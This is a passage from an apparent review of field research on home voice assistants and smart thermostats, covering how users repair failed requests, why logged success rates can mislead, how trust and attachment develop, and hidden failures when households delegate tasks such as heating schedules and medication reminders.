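*Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues, 2022) followed German families who had never owned a voice assistant. The researchers gave each family an Echo Dot for five weeks in early 2020, visited three times, and obtained complete data from nine families with 17 adults and 11 children. Amazon's logs included recordings of the requests, so the researchers could compare what people said with what Alexa transcribed.

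In one episode, a brother and sister asked Alexa which animal was the most agile. Alexa transcribed the German word for "most agile" at different times as "most venomous", "longest" and "most beloved". It told them about a box jellyfish and a blue whale, and finally said that it liked seahorses. The children gave up. Repeating the question had not helped because Alexa kept mishearing the word in new ways, and its answers did not show them that a single word was the problem.

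Families repeated failed requests word for word less often over time, with the rate falling from 4.49 per 100 requests in the first part of the study to 2.29 in the second. The researchers found no significant change in rephrasing, in speaking louder or more clearly, or in giving up without another attempt. Children and adults did not differ significantly either.

This is weak evidence of learning. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one in repetition would turn up by chance in about one in 21 studies (p = 0.047). Mavrina and colleagues also ran the same test on four behaviours. The chance of at least one false alarm in four independent tests with a 5% threshold is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

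Less repetition would not necessarily mean that more requests succeeded. For every 100 requests, the families abandoned 10.8 failed episodes and repaired about 2, a repair rate of only around 15%. Families who abandoned more requests were less satisfied with Alexa, but the number they repaired was not significantly related to their satisfaction.

The clearest evidence of learning comes from one person, an Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome whom Caterina Senette followed for nine months in *Interacting with Alexa*. Retries after failed requests fell from about 20% in the early months to below 10% in the last ones. The rank correlation between month and retry rate was −0.983, where −1 would mean that the rate fell every month. The woman's requests also succeeded more often over time.

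Practice helped Senette only where Alexa accepted an alternative word or pronunciation. She describes having trouble with the wake word at first and saying "Alessa", then realising that her pronunciation did not have to be perfect. She did not normally use the word "stop", but found that Italian words such as "basta" and "salta" often worked instead. She never found a substitute for "notification", and requests that depended on that word kept failing.

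Mahmood and colleagues saw no such progress. Their participants' error rate was 26.5% in the first week, then 21.7%, 26.6% and 21.5%. Their success at fixing errors did not clearly improve either, and the researchers conclude that experience alone is not enough for older adults. The weekly number of errors fell from 245 to 80, but only because people were talking to Alexa much less. Someone in one of these homes could easily have noticed fewer errors and thought the assistant was getting better.

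These results conflict less than they seem to. Mavrina and colleagues found a change in one kind of repair, not in the rate of failure, which is compatible with a flat error rate. Only Senette reports both fewer retries and more success, and her participant had far more practice. The participant exchanged 600 to 850 requests and responses with Alexa in a typical month, whereas the homes in Mahmood and colleagues' study averaged about 170 over all four weeks.

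The homes behind that average also differed widely. Two of the 15 homes produced 290 of the 632 errors, while two others produced one each. The pooled error rate therefore mostly reflects a few heavy users, and could stay level even if several lighter users improved.

How well people learn to avoid failures probably depends as much on what they ask for as on how often they ask. Someone who plays music every evening can find a phrase that works and reuse it, but someone who asks about low sodium one day and the price of eggs the next has little chance to apply what they learned from the first failure. Rewording a request also doesn't help when the assistant can't do what the person wants.

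People also need to find out what went wrong. In Cho and Rader's research on Google Home, cited by Mavrina and colleagues, the most common response to a failure was a general apology that the device could not help yet, which gave people the fewest clues about what to change. A wrong answer could be more useful because it might reveal which word the device had misheard.

Without such clues, people can learn false rules. One man in Mahmood and colleagues' study asked Alexa for "a 10-minute warning", and Alexa correctly started a timer. His wife, talking over the reply, told him that he had to say "timer". He asked again using that word and ended up with two timers. Another participant, who had used voice assistants before the study, still tried to use Alexa to switch on lamps that weren't connected to it.

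Age may make learning harder, since some of the older adults forgot phrases that had worked, or forgot that the speaker was there. But none of these researchers compared older and younger adults who had practiced the same requests for the same amount of time. A month of ordinary use did not reduce failures for this group, with an assistant that rarely explained why a request had failed, but this evidence is too limited to show that older adults do not learn.

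### Failures that come with confidence

As Senette's participant became more successful with simple commands, she ran into a new kind of failure. She would ask what was on television that evening and then ask why a particular programme was not listed. Alexa treated the second question as unrelated to the first and replied that it didn't understand. Having to say the wake word before every sentence also made longer conversations harder.

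According to Senette, these difficulties were absent at the start, when the woman mostly gave single commands. They appeared once she felt confident enough to treat Alexa as someone to talk to. Anyone who asked a follow-up question on the first day would have discovered the limitation, but it took months for this user to want to ask one.

Senette based this sequence on her observations in the home and did not count follow-up questions each month. She counted greetings, small talk and similar exchanges, which made up between 10% and 16% of the monthly total and did not rise significantly. This doesn't refute her account, because a follow-up question about a missing television programme is a request for information, and such questions could increase while small talk stays level. To confirm her account, researchers would need to label follow-up questions in the logs and plot how many the user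 attempted and how many failed each month.

Assistants built on language models can handle many such questions. The woman with the medicine reminder asked the ChatGPT skill for help with sleeping, and it advised her to keep her bedroom dark. When she asked why, Alexa cut her off, but she repeated the question and got a relevant answer. As these assistants remove one obstacle, though, users may attempt something harder, which a test based on beginners' questions will not include.

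### Does rising success show that an assistant works?

A manufacturer that sees a household's success rate climb over several months might conclude that its assistant is working well there. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The share of logged requests that succeed has risen.
2. When the log shows a success, the person got what they wanted.
3. The household asks for the same things as before, in the same proportions.
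4. If people get what they want more often from the same requests, the assistant is working well for them.
5. Therefore, the assistant is working well for this household.

Premise 1 can be true simply because people give up sooner. Suppose someone wants ten things from an assistant, eight of which work at once and two of which never work. In the first month they try each failing request three times, so 8 of their 14 attempts succeed, or 57%. Later they try each one only once, so 8 of 10 attempts succeed, or 80%, but they still get the same eight things. A falling retry rate is ambiguous for the same reason, although Senette's participant also had better outcomes, which makes giving up a less likely explanation in her case.

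The exchange about the medicine is a counterexample to premise 2. "Cancel the alert" counts as a success, but the woman had wanted to report that she had taken her medicine. Mavrina and colleagues describe a boy who asked Alexa what he could do with his mother and sister. After that failed, an adult, presumably his mother, tried several wordings and finally got a list of local events by naming their city and leaving out the word "today". The list was useful, but it no longer answered the boy's question, which might have been about a game to play at home.

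Premise 3 is the most likely to fail over months of use, because people tend to drop requests that disappoint them. Imagine an assistant that succeeds with 95% of easy requests, such as timers, and 40% of hard ones, such as unusual questions. If E is the share of requests that are easy, then

success rate = 0.95 × E + 0.40 × (1 − E)

Suppose a user makes 40 easy requests and 60 hard ones in the first month. The assistant succeeds with 38 of the easy requests and 24 of the hard ones, a success rate of 62%. Six months later, the user makes 90 easy requests and 10 hard ones. If the assistant hasn't improved at either kind, it will succeed with an average of 85.5 easy requests and 4 hard ones. Its success rate rises to 89.5%, even though the user gets 20 fewer hard things done.

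The percentages above are invented, but real assistants also handle some tasks better than others. In Mahmood and colleagues' study, Alexa succeeded with 90% of timer requests and 57% of questions. A person who stopped asking questions and kept setting timers would raise their success rate without any change in the software.

The same arithmetic can make an improving assistant look worse. Suppose the user grows more ambitious and returns to 40 easy and 60 hard requests, while an update raises success on the hard ones from 40% to 60%. The overall success rate drops from 89.5% to 74%, although the assistant now completes 36 hard requests instead of 4. A milder version of this may have happened to Senette's participant when she began to ask follow-up questions.

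Even if the first three premises hold, premise 4 attributes to the assistant what its users have learned. A couple who have memorised the right phrases may do well with a speaker that would baffle a visitor. Their success shows that they can manage the assistant, but a new customer will have to learn the same phrases. When a caregiver rewords requests, success depends on that person being at home.

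Researchers can correct for a changing mix of requests by calculating the success rate for each type and applying each period's rates to the same mix. In the invented example, keeping the original 40 easy and 60 hard requests gives a 62% success rate in both months, which correctly shows no improvement. Researchers need to decide which requests are hard before looking at the results, and to count repeated tries at the same task as one attempt.

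Logs don't record the requests that people have stopped making. Researchers can find these by listing what each person tried in the first weeks and asking months later which they still want. If someone says they would still like to ask about their medicine but stopped because it never worked, their high success rate with timers is poor evidence that the assistant serves them well.

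## Trust and attachment over time

Someone who stops asking an assistant about medicine because that never worked has lost trust in it for that task, but may still trust it with timers. Laboratory researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of a short session. At home, trust can change with every failure and with what people learn about the device. Some people also grow fond of an assistant, whether or not it works well.

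### Trust, reliance and attachment

Trust is a person's belief that an assistant will do what they want without harming them. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) measures three parts of trust: ability (the assistant can respond accurately), benevolence (its makers designed it to do what users ask) and integrity (it will not cause harm).

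Relying on an assistant means acting on its output or leaving a task to it, however one feels about it. Some researchers count willingness to act on a system's advice as part of trust, but this makes it harder to notice people who rely on a device they distrust. Garg and Sengupta found several such people among the 18 families they studied. Parents in six families muted the speaker or switched it off when they weren't using it, mostly because they worried about it recording their children. One of these families ran its lights, fan and security system by voice.

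This family apparently thought highly of the speaker's ability but doubted its integrity, a difference that a single trust score would average out. People may also distinguish between a device and its maker. In research led by Valentina Pitardi, most users trusted their assistant but not the company behind it (University of Portsmouth, 2021).

Reliance can also stay the same when trust falls. Baughan and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) with a robot that sometimes moved erratically. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were no less willing to do what it asked.

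Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is at a given task. In Mahmood and colleagues' four-week study, someone who expected Alexa to handle nine out of ten requests of every kind would have trusted its timers the right amount but its answers to questions too much.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular assistant. An attached owner would miss it even if an equally useful replacement arrived the same day, while an owner who only relied on it would not. Attachment can also outlast use. *The robot that stayed* returns to families who had bought Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud, when their children were three to six years old. By 2025 the children were seven to ten, and the researchers interviewed 19 of the original 20 families about life with a retired robot. A nine-year-old has little need for a picture-book reader but may still object if a parent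 tries to give it away, and a usage log would not record that objection.

Trust and attachment are easy to confuse because they often go together. For *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 British owners and measured trust, perceived human-likeness and the sense of a relationship separately. The three were correlated, but many owners could still be exceptions, and a single survey can't establish whether trust leads to a relationship or the other way round.

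### How different failures affect trust

Baughan and colleagues wanted to know which failures damage trust most. They collected 199 real examples from 107 users, sorted them into 12 kinds, and asked 268 other users to imagine that their own assistant had made such mistakes. Each person read one example of each kind and then rated their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100. The average ratings for six of the 12 kinds were:

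| Failure | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Accidental activation | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Gives wrong information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Mishears a word | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Does not react to the wake word | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Keeps listening after the request has ended | 38.5 | 47.0 |

People were most forgiving when they could see how the mistake had happened. One user, watching a fight on television, asked how old Johnny Walker was, and the assistant gave the founding date of the whisky company. Accidental activations also did little damage to trust, presumably because nobody was waiting for a result. The failures at the bottom of the table waste people's time, which interviewees complained about.

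Wrong information did the most harm to integrity, with an average rating of 53.6. In one case, the assistant said that a restaurant was open until 1 am, and the user drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30 pm. The user learned of the error only by acting on the answer, and someone who had asked out of curiosity and stayed at home would have trusted the assistant as much as before.

The ratings rank the failures but don't measure how much each one reduced trust, since nobody rated the assistant before a failure or after a success. Participants also had to treat each scenario as independent, but in a home the wake word may fail several times in one evening, and the fifth failure could matter much more or much less than the first.

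Trust also depended on what was at stake. On a scale from 1 (no trust) to 5 (complete trust), participants who had just read about a failure gave the assistant an average of 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. A laboratory test in which people only ask for music will therefore overstate how much they trust the assistant with riskier tasks.

### Whether trust recovers

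Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about failures they remembered. Participants commonly stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong, kept using it for simpler tasks such as music, and returned to the original task after a while. One person, whose assistant had confused the names of contacts, found contacts manually for the next few calls, then tried the assistant again while walking to the car with keys in one hand.

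Some losses of trust were narrower and lasted longer. One user whose assistant had trouble with a band's name kept using it for music but remained wary of asking for certain musicians. Another never got their assistant to play a song in a different language and concluded that it could not understand other languages.

Trust can recover this way without becoming more accurate. A week of successful music requests gives a person almost no evidence about whether the assistant can now tell two contacts apart. The person with the keys may have tried again because the mistake had faded from memory, or because having only one hand free made the assistant more useful than usual. The second attempt provides relevant evidence, and a mistake does little harm if the person notices the wrong name before the call connects.

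These accounts also come from people who had kept using assistants. All 12 used one at least once a week, and 11 used one on a phone, but only six had one on a smart home device. Relying on memory is another weakness. Nobody in the interviews mentioned a wake word that failed, although this was among the most damaging failures in the survey. Baughan and colleagues suggest that future researchers introduce failures deliberately and record people's reactions in diaries or through short questions during the day.

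Kim and Choudhury (2021), in *Exploring older adults' perception and use of smart speaker-based voice assistants*, gave Google Home speakers to 12 people aged 65 or over who lived alone in two senior communities, and interviewed them every other week for 16 weeks. Three did not finish. Early difficulties with operating the speaker, such as unfamiliarity with the wake word, went away, but functional errors persisted. The speaker said it did not understand 754 of the 2,242 logged requests (33.6%).

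Participants came to accept that the speaker would not know everything or always respond correctly, and Kim and Choudhury think this growing tolerance helped them keep using it. Their trust could well have been calibrated, since a person who expected about one request in three to fail would have been close to the recorded rate. But that rate counts only failures the speaker announced. If the speaker also gave wrong answers that sounded right, the true failure rate was higher, and people may have trusted its answers too much.

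### Attachment in children and adults

The clearest descriptions of attachment to home assistants involve young children. Garg and Sengupta had logs from 12 children aged seven or under and 18 older ones, counting five children in both groups because they moved from the younger to the older during the period the logs covered. A five-year-old boy told the researchers that the speaker preferred blue to red and liked apples, as he did, and that he missed it when he was away. A six-year-old girl with anxiety and mild depression had named the speaker in her room after a friend who had died and dressed it in a silk scarf.

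This attachment lasted well beyond the first weeks. For six months, one girl, who was four at the start, asked the speaker at least every other week whether it loved her. If it replied that they were best friends, she counted it among her best friends until it gave a different answer. She eventually stopped asking. The younger child in the New York family also stopped expressing affection in her commands after about a year. From her logs alone, the researchers would have concluded that the attachment was over, but when they interviewed her, she still treated the speaker as a person.

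Children over seven mostly treated the speaker as a machine. They tested its intelligence, called it stupid when it failed, and valued it for information, schedules and entertainment. The age comparison is largely between different children, each interviewed only once, so it can't show whether children grow out of their attachment at about seven. Researchers would need to interview the same children before and after that age.

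A survey of parents by the Digital Wellness Lab similarly found that beliefs that could support a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond like a viewer's with a television character, were stronger in younger children. Politeness declined much less with age than these beliefs did. Parents reported that 71% of children aged three to five often or always said "please" or "thank you" to the assistant, compared with 63% of those aged ten to twelve. Politeness is therefore a weak sign of attachment, because children who regard the speaker as a machine may be polite out of habit.

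Parents depended on the speakers without this kind of bond. In Garg and Sengupta's study, parents in 11 families acknowledged depending on Google Home, but the researchers found none who treated it as a person. Parents in five families made use of their children's attachment to it. They had the speaker tell the children to tidy up or eat their vegetables, using a command, available until the end of 2018, that made it repeat whatever a person said. One father worried that he was leaving part of his job as a parent to a machine.

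*Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members*, by Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues, is the longest study of such bonds. It surveyed 128 parents online every six months for two and a half years. Each had at least one child and one voice assistant at home. The parents reported how often they and their children used the assistant and how connected each felt to it. The researchers then tested whether social feelings, usefulness and human-likeness influenced use and connection.

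Parents who enjoyed the assistant, or who would be sad if it were gone, used it more. Seeing it as a friend had no significant influence on how often they used it, and few parents felt strongly that it was one. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that parents value the assistant as a useful and enjoyable tool but resist seeing it as a friend.

Sadness at losing an assistant is an ambiguous measure of attachment, though. A parent might be sad because they feel a bond with it or because they would have to control every lamp by hand again. Asking parents how they would feel about replacing it with an identical assistant from another company would help separate the two. The reports about children are also second-hand. The mother of the girl who asked for the speaker's love knew about it, but parents may know less about what an older child says to a speaker in private. As in any survey this long,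 less attached parents may also have dropped out, which would make parents overall look more attached than they are.

Kim and Choudhury describe some companionship between older adults who live alone and their speakers. Small talk made up 12.1% of the logged exchanges, or about 271 exchanges in 16 weeks, which is one to two per person per week. This total covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether companionship grew, and people may also chat with a speaker to amuse themselves. In *Interacting with Alexa*, small talk did not rise significantly over the nine months, although the woman used the assistant regularly throughout.

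Most of these studies tested assistants with short, fixed replies. Language models can sustain a conversation, so attachment may be more common with them, including among adults. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial of chatbots, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

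### From one questionnaire to six months

Suppose 50 people use a company's new assistant for an hour and rate their trust in it at 75 out of 100 on average. The company predicts that its customers will trust the assistant about as much after six months.

Baughan and colleagues asked participants whether most people can be trusted. Those who trusted people more also rated the assistant higher on ability and integrity, even after reading about the same failures. This general trust probably changes little in half a year, so a short test may predict reasonably well which customers will be more trusting. Some interviewees returned to a task after a failure, which suggests that a single bad experience need not lower trust permanently.

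But the company is predicting the level of trust, so the hour-long session has to include the tasks people care about and the failures they will meet at home, in roughly the right proportions. Kim and Choudhury's participants had early trouble that later disappeared and errors that persisted. An hour with a new user overstates the early trouble, and it also understates the persistent errors if the set tasks are easy.

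The company also assumes that people already know what they need to know. Twelve children in Garg and Sengupta's study became worried when the researchers told them that Google stored recordings of their commands. One 15-year-old called it creepy. The children had been talking to the speaker for months, and it had not failed at anything. Any trust score measured before that conversation would have depended on their not knowing about the recordings.

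The New York family, which unplugged its speaker and later started using it again, is a harder case for the company. If the family had filled out questionnaires in the first, tenth and fiftieth weeks, it could have given three very different scores.

A stable average wouldn't prove the company right either. If 25 of the 50 people go from 75 to 95 and the other 25 go from 75 to 55, the average is still 75, but half of them now have serious doubts. The company would need to question the same people twice, including those who had stopped using the assistant, and report how much each person's score had changed.

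Surveying people who already own the product might be cheaper. *The Google family home*, for example, draws on 370 Dutch parents who had owned a Google speaker for at least six months. But this kind of sample has survivorship bias, since it leaves out anyone who got rid of a speaker they distrusted.

### Accurate trust and habitual trust

Over time, a person's trust in an assistant can become more accurate, as their expectations move towards its real success rate at each task, or habitual, as they stop paying attention to whether it is right. Both changes can produce the same steady questionnaire scores, regular use and less checking of answers. In *Interacting with Alexa*, a woman's use of the assistant followed her daily routines and resumed after an interruption, which fits either explanation.

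Experience makes trust accurate only if people find out about errors. Someone who sets a timer for pasta will soon notice if it doesn't ring, but someone who asks when a queen was born may never learn that the answer was wrong. After a year, the same person could judge the timers' reliability accurately but trust the historical answers out of habit. Language models probably widen this difference because they often give fluent answers, some of them false, where earlier assistants would have apologized for not knowing.

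Trust also depends on factors that have little to do with reliability. Baughan and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which the quality of an assistant's information did not affect users' trust, but the quality of the interaction, including its manner and responsiveness, did. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes University of Kansas research in which a more human-like voice made an assistant more enjoyable. That enjoyment made the assistant seem less of a security risk, although a pleasant voice does not make a device more secure.

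To separate accurate from habitual trust, researchers could ask people to predict success for each task, for instance how many of their next ten questions the assistant will answer correctly. They would compare these predictions with the real results:

calibration gap = average over tasks of |expected success − actual success|

Suppose an assistant succeeds with 90% of timers, 83% of weather requests and 57% of questions. A new owner who expects 90% for everything is wrong by 0, 7 and 33 percentage points, an average gap of about 13. If the owner expects 90%, 85% and 60% after six months, the average gap has shrunk to less than 2 points, and their trust has become more accurate. An owner who still expects 90% for everything has not learned how the assistant's reliability differs between tasks, however comfortable they feel with the device.

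People have to check the answers to measure the actual success rates, since a log may record a confident mistake as a success. A small gap between expected and actual rates doesn't prove that a user's trust depends on the assistant's reliability, because habitual trust can be accurate by luck. Someone who only sets timers and correctly expects them to work 90% of the time might go on expecting that if the timers became unreliable.

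A stricter test is therefore to see what happens when reliability changes:

responsiveness = change in expected success / change in actual success

Suppose weather forecasts drop from 83% correct to 63%. A person who lowers their expectation from 85% to 70% has a responsiveness of 15/20, or 0.75. Someone who still expects 85% has a responsiveness of 0, which is what habitual trust would look like. Researchers could introduce harmless errors with participants' advance consent, or wait for a software update that makes the assistant better or worse at a task. They should also record whether participants start checking answers again, because some may notice the change and act on it without revising the number they give in an interview.

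Asking people every week to predict how often the assistant will be right could disturb their habits, because they may begin to watch it more closely than they otherwise would. Researchers could estimate this effect by asking some households every week and others only before and after the change.

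## Delegation

Delegation means leaving an assistant to decide or act without a fresh command each time. A person who tells an assistant to turn off a lamp can see whether it goes out. If the assistant is supposed to turn it off every night unprompted, the person can stop thinking about it, and may not find out for weeks that the lamp has been staying on. The success rate alone doesn't show how much a failure matters, because one that someone notices at once may waste a few seconds, while an unnoticed one can repeat every day.

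### Four kinds of delegation

A single command hardly counts as delegation, but it is a useful baseline for the other three cases.

| What the person provides | Example | Who usually notices an error | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | "Turn off the heating" | The person who spoke | Within seconds or minutes |
| A routine they wrote | The heating goes down at 11 pm | Whoever is in the room | When the routine next runs at a bad moment |
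| Behaviour for a system to learn from | A thermostat builds its own schedule | Someone who feels uncomfortable or checks the records | Minutes to months later |
| A goal for an agent to pursue | "Keep my internet bill down" | The user, or an outsider such as a shop | When the agent asks for approval, after the damage, or never |

An alarm for 6:50 takes a single command, but a mistake in it can go unnoticed until morning. A routine can run exactly as written and still be wrong, for example because someone in the house has started working nights. People don't write the rules that a learning system follows, so they may have nothing to compare its actions with.

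Xu and colleagues use the term "agency closure" for the steps that should surround an action. The system gets authorisation, acts, observes the result, compares it with what the user intended, corrects any mismatch and reports back. After a single command, the person usually checks the result without thinking about it. When a household delegates the task, its members often stop checking, and the system may not check either.

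### Forecast and measured savings

Smart thermostats are well suited to studying delegation because they act several times a day and energy meters record the result. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two randomised field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. About half were offered a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, and the rest kept their old thermostats. Installers fitted the new device in 73% of the homes offered one. The meter data covered the 18 months from July 2012 to December 2013.

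This thermostat mainly ran a schedule that the household had entered, so it belongs with routines. People could override the schedule at any time on the device, on the web or by phone. For homes like these, California's official engineering estimates predicted modest savings, which the meters did not confirm:

| | Forecast change | Measured change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
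| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. They rule out the forecast for gas but not for electricity, although Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimates rule out both. Homes with the new thermostat used about 4% less electricity on 18 days when the utility asked customers to cut back. But the researchers also tested many other conditions, including temperature, humidity and hour of the day, and that many tests would produce a few such results by chance.

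Engineering models typically compare a smart thermostat programmed for maximum savings with an old one left at one temperature all day. Few households use either thermostat this way. Someone with an old thermostat may turn the heating down before going to work, and someone with a smart one may turn it up from bed.

Brandon and colleagues examined almost four million logged events from 372 homes to find out what people did with the new thermostats. Most households entered a schedule on the day of installation. The average scheduled heating setting was 64°F (18°C), below the 68°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

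An override can be a sensible way to divide the task between a household and its thermostat, rather than a sign that the schedule has failed. Some households set the heating so low in the morning that it was effectively off, then turned it up whenever they got home. This made sense because they knew when they would be back, and the thermostat didn't have that information.

Brandon and colleagues conclude that such behaviour explains the missing savings. They report that homes with an above-median number of scheduled settings used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. The tenth that overrode most often used about 32% more. As they acknowledge, these comparisons are not randomised, so people who schedule carefully may save energy with any thermostat. Homes that were offered the thermostat but do not appear in the event logs used about 12% more gas than the control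 group, even though many of them never had it installed.

The randomised result is therefore strong evidence that the predicted gas savings did not appear. The override data offer a plausible but less certain explanation. The meters also could not measure comfort. A family that used the same amount of gas but came home to a warmer living room may have got what it wanted from the device.

Other thermostats may save more. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports significant average savings from a pilot of the Nest thermostat in Washington State between 2013 and 2015, though savings varied widely between homes. After installation, some people chose higher temperatures and others chose lower ones. The Nest also seemed to change how the homes' heat pumps switched on and off, which could save energy without the occupants doing anything.

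### Living with a thermostat that learns

The Nest, released in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature turns a household's adjustments into a weekly schedule, and Auto-Away changes the temperature when a motion sensor has detected nobody for about two hours. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought a Nest. Ten of them also kept diaries for three weeks.

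The Nest thermostat's Auto-Schedule could not distinguish a habit from an exception. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest began to treat the lower temperature as a daily preference. He had told the researchers in February that the thermostat worked well, but by August he was thinking of removing it and said he felt he had lost control.

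People noticed mistakes mainly when they could feel them. A man working at home got hot, found that the room had reached about 80°F (27°C) because Auto-Away had registered him as out, and switched the feature off. He then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he discovered that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was away. Another participant learned two months after installation that Auto-Away had failed for several days during the hottest week. In four of the ten diary households, the feature failed to turn on at some point when people left, which wasted energy.

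People tried to teach the Nest with limited knowledge of how it learned. One man erased a "crazy" schedule and then made no more than three adjustments a day, so that the device would have less to memorise. When it later stopped learning altogether, he entered the schedule by hand and thought the problem was probably his own fault.

Early on, many owners checked the schedule for odd settings themselves and studied the energy history, a record of when the heating and cooling had run. One man learned from it that his cooling ran for at least ten hours daily. Setting the thermostat a single degree warmer cut this to six or seven hours.

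This attention did not last. For *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation. Many of the 15 people they interviewed had not looked at the schedule or energy history for at least six months, and only two explicitly said they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy.

The researchers asked them to look at both again. In four of the nine households, people were surprised to find that the Nest was not working as they had believed:

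- One man's "away" setting cooled his empty house to 80°F at weekends, although he normally allowed it to reach 85°F on weekdays when he was out. He had never changed the original setting.
- Another had seen on his phone that the Nest was in away mode when he left on a Friday, but it had cooled the house over the weekend.
- A couple thought both of their thermostats were adjusting themselves to the family's needs, but one had no schedule at all.

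Yang and colleagues note that these people would not have noticed the problems without the interviews. One owner, who had not checked his Nest for about a year, said he trusted it partly because "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it". This is an example of habitual trust, since the light has nothing to do with whether the schedule is right.

Four cases out of nine are too few to estimate how common such failures are. Still, the original participants were mostly men with technical skills and a strong interest in new gadgets, so they were probably better able than most people to notice a wrong setting.

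Discomfort also makes corrections one-sided, because people soon turn up the heat in a cold room, but nobody is home to turn it down when an empty house is too warm. The Nest learned from these corrections, so its schedule could gradually shift towards comfort over energy savings, even for owners who had bought it for the savings. California's households showed a similar bias when they overrode their thermostats, although those thermostats did not learn a schedule from the overrides.

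### Counting hidden failures

A hidden failure is one that nobody notices when it happens. The expected number is

hidden failures = actions × failure rate × share of failures that go unnoticed

Suppose a household gives 1,000 commands and 20 fail. People miss only 5% of these failures, which leaves 20 × 0.05 = 1 hidden failure. The household then automates the same 1,000 actions, and only 5 fail. But because nobody is watching, 60% of these failures go unnoticed, which leaves 5 × 0.6 = 3 hidden failures.

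Automation has cut total failures by three-quarters but tripled the hidden ones. The household would remember 19 failures with commands and 2 with automation, so it would think automation was almost ten times as reliable, when it is four times as reliable.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a hidden failure causes. If a noticed failure causes 1 unit of trouble and a hidden one causes *h*, the total is 19 + *h* for commands and 2 + 3*h* for automation, so automation is better when *h* is below 8.5. A lamp left on in an empty room is probably below this limit, while a missed dose of heart medicine is far above it.

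The calculation treats each failure as a single event, but one wrong setting can cool an empty house every weekend for a year. Researchers should therefore record how long failures last as well as how often they happen. Yang and colleagues found such failures by comparing the Nest's records with what its owners believed it was doing.

### The work of making automation fit

Automation also takes work to set up and maintain. *Learning to live in a smart home* (Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017) followed ten households in Loughborough, England, through a nine-month field trial. The research team installed three separate products that together controlled radiators, hot water and appliances and monitored doors, windows and movement. They interviewed people before installation, within two months of it, and after six to nine months.

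Hargreaves and colleagues distinguish three types of work. Cognitive work is finding out what the technology could be used for, practical work is learning to operate it, and symbolic work is deciding what it means to the household and whether it belongs there. Someone who enjoys programming radiators may do the practical work easily, but a partner who feels watched by the sensors may still resist the whole system.

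Several households barely used the equipment for months, partly because it arrived in summer and partly because they could not find time to learn it. Nine households eventually set heating schedules for individual rooms. Only two used conditional rules, such as turning off a radiator when a window is open.

People's use became simpler over time, even as they grew more confident. One participant, an IT developer, said that his family used to set the heating and leave it for six months, until the clocks changed. With the new automated system, they adjusted and administered it more often, so a small job done twice a year became a continuing one.

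By the end of the study, three households had made the technology part of their lives, five used it irregularly and often disliked it, and two had rejected it. Even the first three had dropped most of the advanced features. They kept heating schedules and remote monitoring, which suited their routines, so using less automation may have been good judgement. In one of the two homes that rejected the technology, a woman complained that the computer overrode what she wanted in a room, and arguments with her husband over the settings also contributed to the rejection.

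The trial may have made the work look harder than it would be with a single well-designed product, since no available system did everything the researchers wanted. It may also have made people more persistent, because they had agreed to take part in research. Hargreaves and colleagues saw little sign that people were using the equipment to save energy, though they did not report measured energy use. Some participants worried that warming rooms before they got home would use more energy.

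### Reminders: help or dependence?

In one of the successful households, the remote heating control had a minor malfunction. "We didn't realize how dependent on it we were," a participant said. Losing this control was inconvenient, but dependence matters more when an assistant helps someone take medicine.

In *Interacting with Alexa*, the assistant reminded a woman with Down syndrome to take her medicine and do other tasks, such as putting on her glasses before going out. Over nine months, she followed 1,280 of the 1,350 prompts that called for an action (95%), including all 270 medication reminders. Before that, her caregiver had done most of the reminding, and she had taken her medicine an estimated 50% of the time. In this kind of routine, remembering the task is delegated to the assistant, but the person still carries it out.

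The size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier figure is an estimate, whereas the later one is a count. But a poor estimate is unlikely to explain all of it. If she had already been taking 95% of her doses, and each dose was independent, the chance of 270 in a row without a miss would be about one in a million (0.95²⁷⁰). If the reminders were not responsible, a better explanation would be that she took her medicine more reliably because someone was recording it. Senette also thinks varying the timing of some prompts helped keep the woman's attention.

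Needing a reminder, like needing glasses, is not a failure. Relying on the assistant becomes harmful if the woman, or the people around her, would manage worse without it than they did before it arrived. An outage would help show whether this had happened. If she still took nearly every dose, the reminders would have helped her form a habit. If she went back to taking about half, she would have lost the benefit but be no worse off than before. A drop to 20% would suggest harmful dependence, perhaps because her caregiver had got out of the habit of reminding her.

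The speaker was switched off throughout August 2025, so a record of the doses the woman took that month would be especially informative. Researchers would also need to know whether the caregiver had taken over the reminders. Otherwise, they might credit the woman with a habit of remembering her doses when the caregiver had been reminding her.

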